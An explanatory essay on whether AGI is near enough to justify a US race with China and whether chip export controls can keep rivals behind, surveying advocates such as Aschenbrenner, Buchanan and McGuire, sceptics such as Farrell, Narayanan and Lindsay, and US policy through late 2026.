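# Is AGI close enough to justify a national race, and can rivals be kept from it?

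## What a race strategy for AGI is, and what it assumes

A race strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a government policy of reaching AGI before a rival does, usually combined with measures to slow the rival down. The United States has followed something like it towards China since 2022. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell writes that he does not believe AGI is about to arrive, and that he suspects future technologies are much harder to control than national security thinkers suppose. He is responding in particular to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser; Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. All three have argued for denying China the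 most powerful chips so that America reaches AGI first and turns that into a lasting lead.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes a strategy with an offensive half, in which Washington helps American companies pursue AGI, and a defensive half, in which it holds back China's progress. A writer for the Lowy Institute objects that the word "race" suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and even a decisive edge for the winner. Advocates of racing mostly believe in that edge, though they differ on how large it would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Advocates typically avoid the phrase, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*; Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" instead. For policy, a decisive advantage can mean something between these,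 a lead large and lasting enough to let one state impose its will on the others.

### What the words mean

AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at those tasks. People who write about policy use both words loosely, so a forecast that sounds reckless under one definition can sound almost unremarkable under another. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, in Foreign Affairs, requires only that an AGI system equal or surpass humans across "a wide range" of cognitive tasks, which the models of late 2026 arguably already do. Pottinger and Amodei described something closer to superintelligence than to AGI in an article that Farrell quotes in a January 2025 essay for Programmable Mutter. They wrote that by 2027, AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields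 of science and engineering.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, defines it as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field. Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, add that it can improve itself. This matters because an AI that outdid every living scientist could still give its makers a lead of only a few months, if rivals built their own soon afterwards. The lead might become permanent if AI sped up the research that produces better AI. Farrell includes this feedback loop in his account of what believers in AGI expect. So when Farrell doubts that AGI is near and Sullivan asks whether superintelligence is coming, they are discussing roughly the same thing.

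The US government has since made the vocabulary more confusing. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term has the same definition "artificial intelligence" already had in US law. It means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, which seems to cover even a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

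Usage has not settled. Giella found both terms on the same State Department web page, and Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that less than a week before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence", by which they meant one type of AI. A ban on "superintelligence" would therefore apply to machines far beyond the best human minds, while a federal programme to promote "Super Intelligence" would apply to all AI.

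### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train it by running an algorithm over an enormous body of data on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called its weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who has the finished weights and the chips to run the model can use it. The industry calls the computing power used to train and run models "compute".

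| Ingredient | What kind of thing it is | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, with the data centres and electricity they need | Physical goods | Buy them, smuggle them, rent them abroad, or build a chip industry |
| Data | Information | Collect it, buy it or steal it |
| Algorithms and training methods | Information | Read the research, spy, or work them out independently |
| Skilled people | Know-how in people's heads | Hire them or train them |
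| Weights | Information, in the form of computer files | Steal them, or download them if the developer has published them |

A rival can also get some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on the first one's outputs, which is called distillation.

American policy settled on chips mostly because officials can stop physical goods at a port much more easily than they can stop a file or an idea. Sullivan and Feldman think the model itself may be easy for rivals to copy, while the quality and scale of the hardware, infrastructure and skilled workforce may be far harder to reproduce. Chips also offered a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. American firms design the most advanced AI chips, and manufacturers build them with tools from allied countries, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay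 ahead of China* (2023).

The physical and the informational overlap, though, because a data centre full of chips may also hold weights, training data and traces of the methods. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, reports the worry that a government hosting an American data centre could use its physical access to steal all of these. Control of chips protects a lead only to the extent that capability depends on having the best chips.

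### Farrell's four claims

Farrell thinks that Silicon Valley and the national security establishment had come to share a view of the world, which he calls the New Washington Consensus. He gives much of the credit for it to Eric Schmidt, who led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Farrell summarizes the view as four claims: rivalry between the United States and China matters above everything else, AGI is very near, whoever reaches it first will probably win, and America's great advantage is its chokehold on the chips needed to train powerful AI.

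Farrell says that he first relied on informal conversations with people in Washington to learn what officials believed. He also quotes Graham Webster's later reporting in WIRED, based on interviews with people who had served under Biden. Webster found that key officials thought AI was approaching one or more thresholds that could give a nation major military and economic advantages, but only some of them thought that AGI or a self-improving system might be close. Farrell guesses that the prospect of a self-improving system was the main justification for the policy, because a country that had one could accept the trade and the leverage over China it lost through the controls.

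Other accounts of the 2022 decision assume less. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) includes the view of Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, that the real cause was a conclusion in the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) attributes the decision to concern for America's lead in AI, which officials saw as critical for national security. Someone could hold either view without expecting AGI. The four claims are probably best read as the boldest version of the official case, the one that would justify almost any sacrifice. If AGI turned out to be decades away, that version would no longer hold, but there would still be a simpler reason to keep the best chips from a military rival.

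### The five bets behind the plan of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published a plan to control the sale of advanced AI chips and the export of some model weights worldwide. Its broader aim was for the United States and its allies to always have more compute than everyone else. Farrell's January essay treats the plan as five bets, two on technology and three on politics, all of which had to succeed.

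A race strategy for AGI assumes that more compute makes for more powerful AI, and that nobody can build a cutting-edge model without the most advanced chips. It also assumes that a vast leap in ability is close and will reinforce itself, so that an advantage over the next couple of years becomes a long-term one. Farrell quotes an unnamed official who put American models six to eighteen months ahead of Chinese ones and concluded that "every minute counts". With such a small lead, that urgency makes sense only if a major advance is due soon.

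The remaining bets are about whether the government could and would carry out the plan. One is that export controls, the rules that forbid sales to named countries or users or require a license for them, work well enough on physical goods. American officials were used to financial sanctions, where they can watch payments pass through central systems, but chip shipments don't pass through any such system. Another bet is that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the small Commerce Department office that runs export controls, could administer a worldwide scheme. The last is that the incoming Trump administration would want to keep the plan. It instead repealed the rule in May 2025, though the repeal did not show whether the bets on scaling and AGI were right.

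### Which claims depend on which

Two of Farrell's four claims, that AGI is close and that withholding chips can keep rivals from it, depend on the bet on scaling. If capability rises with compute, then chips are the right thing to withhold. The same regularity is also a main reason for expecting advanced AI soon. Segal writes that if the scaling laws continue to hold, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. If scaling stopped working, AGI would be further away and chips would matter less. But if researchers find ways to get much more out of each chip, AGI comes closer while withholding chips becomes less effective. Farrell saw a possible hint of this loss of effectiveness in the results that the Chinese company DeepSeek had announced shortly before he wrote.

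Even if AGI is near, being first is decisive only if the research feedback loop is strong and imitation is slow. This makes the ingredients that are only information relevant again. Sullivan and Feldman therefore ask separately whether AI is heading for superintelligence and whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough. They also treat it as an open question whether China is racing to the frontier at all. Farrell names Sullivan among the believers in the four claims, yet by January 2026 Sullivan was presenting three of the strategy's main assumptions as things Washington does not know.

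Farrell's two doubts are linked, because how good the controls have to be depends on when AGI arrives. Farrell concedes that if AGI is imminent, the United States need not get everything right, because it only has to stay ahead for long enough. Imperfect chip controls that delay China by a year may be enough if AGI is two years away. If AGI is twenty years away, the controls have to keep working while China builds its own chip industry, which is much harder. Settling the date would therefore go a long way towards settling the argument about chips. The same is not true of model weights, because a thief who copies a finished model's files immediately wipes out much of a short lead.

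People's positions in the debate tend to follow their timelines. Winter-Levy drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics, and found that tight control appealed most to national security people who expected AI to become dramatically more powerful soon. Support for selling American AI widely came mainly from business and from analysts with longer timelines. The Brookings commentary of February 2026 argues that if superintelligence is not imminent, the case for the toughest chip controls disappears. Its evidence that progress had plateaued is now badly out of date, but the link it draws between timelines and controls does not depend on that evidence.

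None of the five bets corresponds to the claim about rivalry with China, which gives the strategy its purpose. Sullivan still holds this view in *The Tech High Ground* (2026), which describes technology as the central front in the competition between the two countries. A government that feared losing control of AI more than it feared China could accept the claims about AGI and chips and still decide not to race.

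### US policy from October 2022 to late 2026

Both the Biden and Trump administrations pushed American firms ahead in what the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls the "race to AGI", but they disagreed on how much to deny China.

- October 2022: the Biden administration blocked exports to China of certain top chips, among them Nvidia's A100, and of the tools for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023.
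- January 2025: Biden's officials published the worldwide plan. Trump took office and on 23 January signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI.
- May 2025: the Trump administration repealed the worldwide rule.
- July 2025: it released an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". As Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the plan, whichever country dominates AI will reap overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. In the same year Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI, which appears in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025).
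- November 2025: Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by placing America "in a race for global technology dominance".
- December 2025: Trump announced that his administration would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. Sullivan called the decision "nuts". As of late February 2026 no chips had changed hands under it.
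- June 2026: Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that commits the government, among other things, to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.
- September and October 2026: Trump changed the official word for AI, then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

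Trump's administration thus still saw AI as a race with China that would reward whoever came first, but its stated goal was "dominance", where Biden's boldest officials had named AGI, and it loosened some of the controls on China's access to chips. Phenomenal World (2025) interprets the loosening as a hint that the administration had changed its theory of how to compete with China. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term considered it simply a mistake, and told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that it endangered America's economic and military edge in AI.

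## The case for racing and for denying rivals the means

Several people who argue for racing worked on the chip controls. Ben Buchanan was the top AI adviser in the Biden White House. Chris McGuire handled technology and China at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. Buchanan also advises Anthropic and other companies. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. But Buchanan was making part of it in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

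The boldest advocate was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He expects far more from AI than the officials do and has much less faith in chip controls.

### The argument, step by step

1. More compute makes more capable AI. Scaling laws are regularities in how a model's performance improves as its developers add compute and data. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan dates his own conviction to between 2018 and 2020, and gives much of the credit to a 2020 paper by Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic. That summer he urged Washington to stop focusing on data and start focusing on computing power. His colleagues were not all so sure. McGuire recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast from 2026, that some officials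 had no doubt the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility but no guarantee. They went ahead because they expected the controls to pay off either way.

2. AI will soon do much of the research that produces better AI. When Buchanan appeared on The Ezra Klein Show in March 2025, Klein reported what people in AI labs and former officials were telling him: AI that beats humans at almost any cognitive task would arrive within a couple of years, during Trump's term. Pottinger and Amodei had given a similar date that January. Buchanan later pointed to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found a faster way to multiply matrices, an operation at the heart of training AI. He called it the best evidence so far of AI improving AI. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, from September 2025, Chhabra said that Anthropic's engineers used its coding model for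 about 90% of tasks, and that he expected transformative capabilities within three years.

3. A short lead then becomes a decisive one. Aschenbrenner compares it to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's army was the fourth-largest in the world and at least a match for the coalition in numbers, yet a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then be worth more than ten years of ordinary progress, so two or three years would be enough for a second Gulf War. He thinks that even nuclear weapons would not protect the side that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead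 of months might do. All of this depends heavily on the rate, though. If AI only tripled the pace of military research, a three-year lead would be worth nine years of progress.

4. A dictatorship that got there first would be dangerous. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police and soldiers that obey one leader perfectly, so that neither a coup nor a revolt could ever remove him. He admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He also says that he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. Chhabra's worry is more ordinary. He assumes that China's armed forces and intelligence services will get whatever AI its technology companies have, and he describes China as "actively planning military operations against the United States".

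5. Few firms make the chips, and America and its allies can cut off the supply. As McGuire describes the supply chain, five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. Every advanced chip needs some American technology, so Washington claimed authority even over chips that no American company had designed or made. The first Trump administration had used this rule against a single company, Huawei, in 2020. Biden's officials extended it to a whole country for certain types of chip.

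6. So America should withhold the chips and run ahead. Sullivan put the goal in one line in September 2022: "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". An older approach, known as "n minus 2", had let rivals buy technology two generations behind the best. Chhabra says that this idea caught on only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when America no longer had a major enemy preparing to fight it, and that Western governments gave the Soviets no such allowance during the Cold War. Pottinger and Amodei used their January 2025 article, in The Wall Street Journal, to urge the incoming Trump administration to keep the controls and tighten them. Running ahead also takes electricity and building permits, and Chhabra says that Anthropic lobbies on these as well as on export controls.

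### How leaky the controls can be

Advocates don't expect the controls to last forever. Chhabra sees "next to no likelihood" of stopping China from learning to make its own advanced chips. In his account, China buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes out the American supplier, then competes for that supplier's customers elsewhere. He cares about the years before China catches up in chips because he expects the important period, when AI becomes transformative, to be over by then.

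Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, heard a blunter version from the head of a major AI lab. The lab head said it did not matter if the controls leaked or failed to last, because America only had to slow China down for three or four years and then "we're done". Mallaby places the conversation two or three years before the 2026 recording, so that period would end between 2026 and 2028.

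On that view, a smuggled chip matters mainly if it helps China catch up before the window closes. McGuire worries more about smuggling and wants a crackdown, but he doesn't think the loopholes make the strategy wrong, and he expects the controls to become more punishing with time. He says he wasn't surprised that DeepSeek produced a strong model under the controls in early 2025. By private estimates he cites, the real cost was probably nearer $500 million than the company's published figure, and a state-backed effort could afford that. But the compute needed for a frontier model keeps rising, so a fixed number of smuggled chips covers less of it each year. McGuire estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce only about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute in total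 to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, unless America sells it a lot more.

McGuire also gives some reasons for doubt. Chinese developers can distill American models, and the better those models get, the more there is to copy. So although he expects the gap to widen as AI improves itself, he does not expect China to stand still. He also admits that a Chinese company can legally train a model on an American cloud service. Mallaby suggested that Chinese labs were only three to six months behind, and that a country that put AI to use faster could easily make up such a gap. McGuire replied that a lead of 18 to 24 months would be too big to make up that way, but that is the lead he hopes for, and Mallaby was asking about the one America had. McGuire's stronger answer was that if China is faster at putting AI to use, equally good Chinese models would leave America even worse off.

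A bigger problem for the window argument is that it depends on AI transforming the balance of power before China has built its own chip industry, and the officials mostly deny that they were counting on that. Buchanan says the controls made sense without any assumptions about AGI, and that the official justification was about nuclear weapons and code-breaking. McGuire says the administration's thinking never depended on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an ever faster rate.

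Chhabra is more candid about the official justification. He says nuclear modelling was the easiest thing to understand in 2022, but it wasn't done at a scale that the controls would really affect, and much of the focus was already on where language models were heading. These recollections count somewhat against Farrell's guess that the prospect of a self-improving system was the main reason for the policy. People tend to remember their own reasoning as sounder than it was, and Buchanan and McGuire were defending a policy they had helped to write. But if they are right, the official case was that a larger lead is always better than a smaller one. That is reasonable to believe about a military rival, but it doesn't explain why leaks would stop mattering after three or four years.

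### Buying time for caution

Advocates also argue that a large lead makes AI safer. Critics usually blame racing for cutting corners, and Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be terrible for safety, which is why he wants a wide lead. He expects that the leader will sometimes need to slow down. It might stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it can control the new systems, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it trustworthy. A country with a two-year lead would have time for that, but Aschenbrenner thinks one with a two-month lead would race on "no holds barred" out of fear of what its rival was about to build.

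He considers an early safety treaty with China fanciful. If a few months' lead could be decisive, then whichever side cheated first could win everything, and each side would expect the other to cheat. Once America had clearly won, he would have it offer to share the peaceful benefits and leave China's internal affairs alone if China accepted safety rules and limits on proliferation. He models this deal on America's offers of help with civilian nuclear power in return for promises not to build bombs.

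McGuire says that Biden's officials considered managing AI jointly with China but decided this would be "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead. They doubted that China would cooperate in good faith because, in McGuire's view, it sees arms control as something America used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. Mallaby thinks that by treating China as the danger, America gave up a possible partner in keeping powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states. On a recent trip to China, he found academics and company heads debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions. McGuire does not rule out cooperation later, and points out that America and Russia quietly worked together on locks that stop a thief from arming a stolen nuclear weapon, even while they were enemies in most other ways.

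The safety argument works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety. A government that believes a few months could decide everything will find it very hard to give up six of them, and it can always conclude that its lead is not big enough yet. The same belief also makes a lead more dangerous to hold. Aschenbrenner expects that the side falling behind would have a strong incentive to attack its opponent's data centres before the leader pulled away for good.

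### Three versions of the strategy

Biden's officials wanted to deny China chips and stay ahead, and left most of the building to private companies. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, at best, America's lead in compute "buys us time", and that if America wastes the time, "we get zero points". He divides the competition into three parts: making the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them in national security. He thinks America could make the best models and still lose the wider competition. He compares this with the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans learned to use properly in the Second. He would count it as a failure if America had the best AI in the world but its armed forces had barely changed. He says he would never advise a country to bet its whole future on superintelligence, or to give up its lead in AI.

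This version included few plans for using the time. Klein pressed Buchanan on why people who expected such enormous change had so few ideas beyond chip controls. Buchanan answered that one can see a technology coming without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028, and that his team had laid foundations for its successors. He also would have liked to restrict chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, sooner and more aggressively. His interviewer noted that exports of the equipment to China had doubled after the controls came in.

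Aschenbrenner wants a state-run project on the scale of the Manhattan Project because he doesn't think private companies can handle superintelligence. He calls the chip controls "incredibly prescient" but doubts that they can keep China out of the race. In 2024 he argued that chips of a type China could already make were good enough, and that the main limit on the biggest data centres would be electricity. By his figures, China had added about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. He left open how many chips China could make, and McGuire's estimate of Huawei's output suggests that this was a bigger constraint than he thought. Aschenbrenner worried most about theft. He thought that algorithms accounted for at least half of progress in AI, that someone could pass on the key ones in an hour-long call, and that security at American labs was so poor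 that China could easily steal them.

He would therefore count it as a failure if America kept every chip at home but let China steal the algorithms or the weights. He considers a Chinese victory the worst outcome, and thinks it could end freedom and democracy for a century or more. He would not be happy with a narrow American win either, because neither side would have had room to be careful.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security effects of trade with China, also recommended that lawmakers fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. Its definition of AGI included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most people call superintelligence. By the Commission's reasoning, if the United States failed, China would acquire such a system first.

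The Trump administration wants to build fast and refuses to slow down, but it is also willing to sell China some chips. McGuire calls its chip policy "incoherent". In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's export rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. McGuire points out that the administration's own action plan calls for keeping AI compute from America's adversaries. He thinks H200 sales could give China about as much compute in a year as it can make itself. Supporters of the sales often argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and Chhabra responds by asking for an example of any industry where that has worked.

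The refusal to slow down became explicit in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei, who had argued for winning the race, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day, he said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said there could be guardrails but named none, blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and suggested that winning would help with the risks.

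On 29 September, Trump got six AI companies to sign a one-page safety accord that he called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation, with companies to use outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and only a vague mention of possible future laws. Anthropic's Amodei signed but called it just "a start". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition.

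Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the federal government's work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as he wrote in a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the government's new name for all AI. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the group, and that its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Trump's adviser David Sacks. They have 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

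Trump did not say what powers the Force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Still, the Force has shown some interest in safety. When it started work in mid-October, it told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The Trump administration sees failure as losing the lead to China, and a slowdown as a step towards it. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that America could pause without being overtaken. Trump cited America's lead as a reason to keep going, and he has not said how large it must be before he would accept a pause, or what would count as winning.

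## The case that AGI is not close and rivals cannot be held back

Many people share Farrell's doubts, though often for different reasons. Some think today's AI is the wrong kind of thing to become a mind. Others expect it to become very capable but still take decades to change much. A few mainly object that pursuing AGI distracts Washington from other priorities. A new result in AI can refute one of these arguments without affecting the others.

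### AI as a social technology

Farrell's own argument starts from what language models are. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi set it out at length in a May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare large models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a category mistake to see a model as an early version of an agent with its own motives.

All of these work by what Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-graining, replacing something too complex to handle with a simpler version. A price sums up much about how a thing is made and who wants it, so a buyer can decide without knowing any of that. A census does something similar for a government. A language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of writing, and its users are dealing, through a machine, with the people who wrote it. But coarse-graining loses detail, and training a statistical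 model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations. Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect models to do badly with anything genuinely new, perhaps without any sign that they are failing.

They trace the belief in AGI to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's "Singularity", the moment when AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence and transforms everything. In their view, the real Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and AI is another stage of it, perhaps as important as markets or bureaucracy. If they are right, countries will gain from AI mostly by reorganising themselves around it, and who trains a particular model first will matter much less.

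Farrell thinks the belief that AGI is close has already done harm. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, he recalls talking to someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, before it properly got going. Farrell suggested that tearing out the government's capacity to make decisions would be bad for America. The person replied, roughly, "so what?", because they expected AGI by late 2026.

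It is hard to infer what AI cannot do from what it is made of, which is a problem for the argument. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, explain this using the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which is restless and alive, and intellect, the knowledge that people have fixed in writing. Mathematicians often find new ideas by combining insights from distant parts of this written knowledge. AI agents can now do some of this too, and check the results in Lean, a computer language for validating proofs.

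That is a plausible account of how the agents work, but the case for racing does not depend on AI being a mind. If recombining what people have written is enough to solve Navier-Stokes, it might also be enough to design weapons or better AI.

### Effects at the speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so the effects would come slowly "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Their argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, quotes much of their evidence.

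Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, and cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are so dangerous. Much knowledge about medicine or economic policy comes from experiments on people, and societies are unlikely to let AI run those as fast as it can. Chatbots have spread rapidly, and 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted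 for at most 3.5% of working hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country six months behind on models would have years to catch up on everything else. But they leave out military AI because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. This omission greatly limits how far their argument can be used against a race strategy, since advocates of a race expect the decisive advantage to be military.

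### A race with no finish line

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call any policy built around reaching AGI "inherently dubious". They point out that researchers cannot agree on how to define AGI, so no one knows what would count as reaching it. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that scholars also dispute what intelligence and generality are, so a definition may be hard to settle.

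Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to develop more like electricity. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and alternating current arrived in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't get power outlets until many years later, and nobody captured the whole market. A German invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company, which won through better production rather than better engines.

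They want the United States to treat the AI race as a marathon by teaching public employees to use AI, modernising the government's data systems, spending billions on procurement and giving university researchers better tools. They still want officials to think about AGI, and they admit that some of the best policies for adoption, such as investing in electricity, would also bring AGI closer.

The lack of a definition is a good reason not to write "AGI" into a law or a spending programme, because nobody could tell when the programme had succeeded. But it does not show that any particular dangerous ability is far away. A government could race for something easier to define, such as AI that can do an AI researcher's job. Their technical evidence is also out of date. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, they listed "shallow reasoning" among the best models' remaining weaknesses,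 which is hard to reconcile with AI solving Navier-Stokes a year later.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu gave similar advice for different reasons in a 2025 New York Times article, which Farrell quotes in Programmable Mutter. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and wasting chances to use existing AI. They thought China was much more focused on using it. Their complaint depends less on when AGI arrives than the other arguments do, because a country can neglect adoption whether AGI is near or far. But they also wrote that science had found no clear path to AI that surpasses people, and neglecting adoption would do much less harm if such AI were about to arrive.

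Joseph Webster (2025) suggests in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* that an all-out push for AGI could mean scrapping a new fighter aircraft or attack submarine. If AGI then failed to appear, China could be left with the stronger industry. Webster prefers steady adoption for now, but he considers outright scepticism the riskiest position, because a country that bet against AI would have few ways to recover if it was wrong.

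### Judgement in war, and who profits from the threat

The firmest sceptic is Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech. His paper *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area of cognition, which is a demanding standard. His main reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn".

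Lindsay applies this to war. Armed forces describe decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors now do much of the observing, automated weapons do some of the acting, and AI fills in missing data. But people still supply the judgement that guides the whole loop, including the goals and values, just as they did in the Bronze Age. Lindsay thinks that automating more of the other work makes armed forces depend even more on people.

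He also asks who profits from talk of AGI. AI companies attract investment, and defence contractors can sell more weapons by raising the prospect of a Chinese victory. Even companies that ask for safety regulation stand to gain, because regulation makes it harder for smaller companies to compete. Lindsay worries more about a financial crash after the hype than about superintelligence.

These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but a warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. If calls to build faster and calls for regulation are both self-serving, it is hard to see what a company could say to count against Lindsay's suspicion. His point about judgement is more interesting, but it doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. A general who made every decision personally could still win easily if AI had supplied much better weapons and broken the enemy's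 codes.

### Why rivals are hard to hold back

The doubts about control have separate grounds, and most of them would apply to almost any technology.

Knowledge leaks because researchers publish, change jobs and talk to each other, and rivals can learn a lot from a product once it is on sale. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, notes that adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems if they can learn from the public models those systems are built on.

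Rivals also find substitutes. A country that loses a foreign supplier has a strong reason to build its own, and its companies gain customers who cannot buy elsewhere. Sometimes the country can also retaliate. Farrell and the political scientist Abe Newman argue that America is no longer the only power with chokepoints. They quote Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said in June 2025 that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, and report that Washington was scaling back its own threats to get a deal.

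Companies have their own reasons to resist export controls. A firm that complies loses sales, while the whole country shares any gain in security. The firm will therefore lobby for looser rules and look for products that the existing rules allow, as Nvidia did with the H20.

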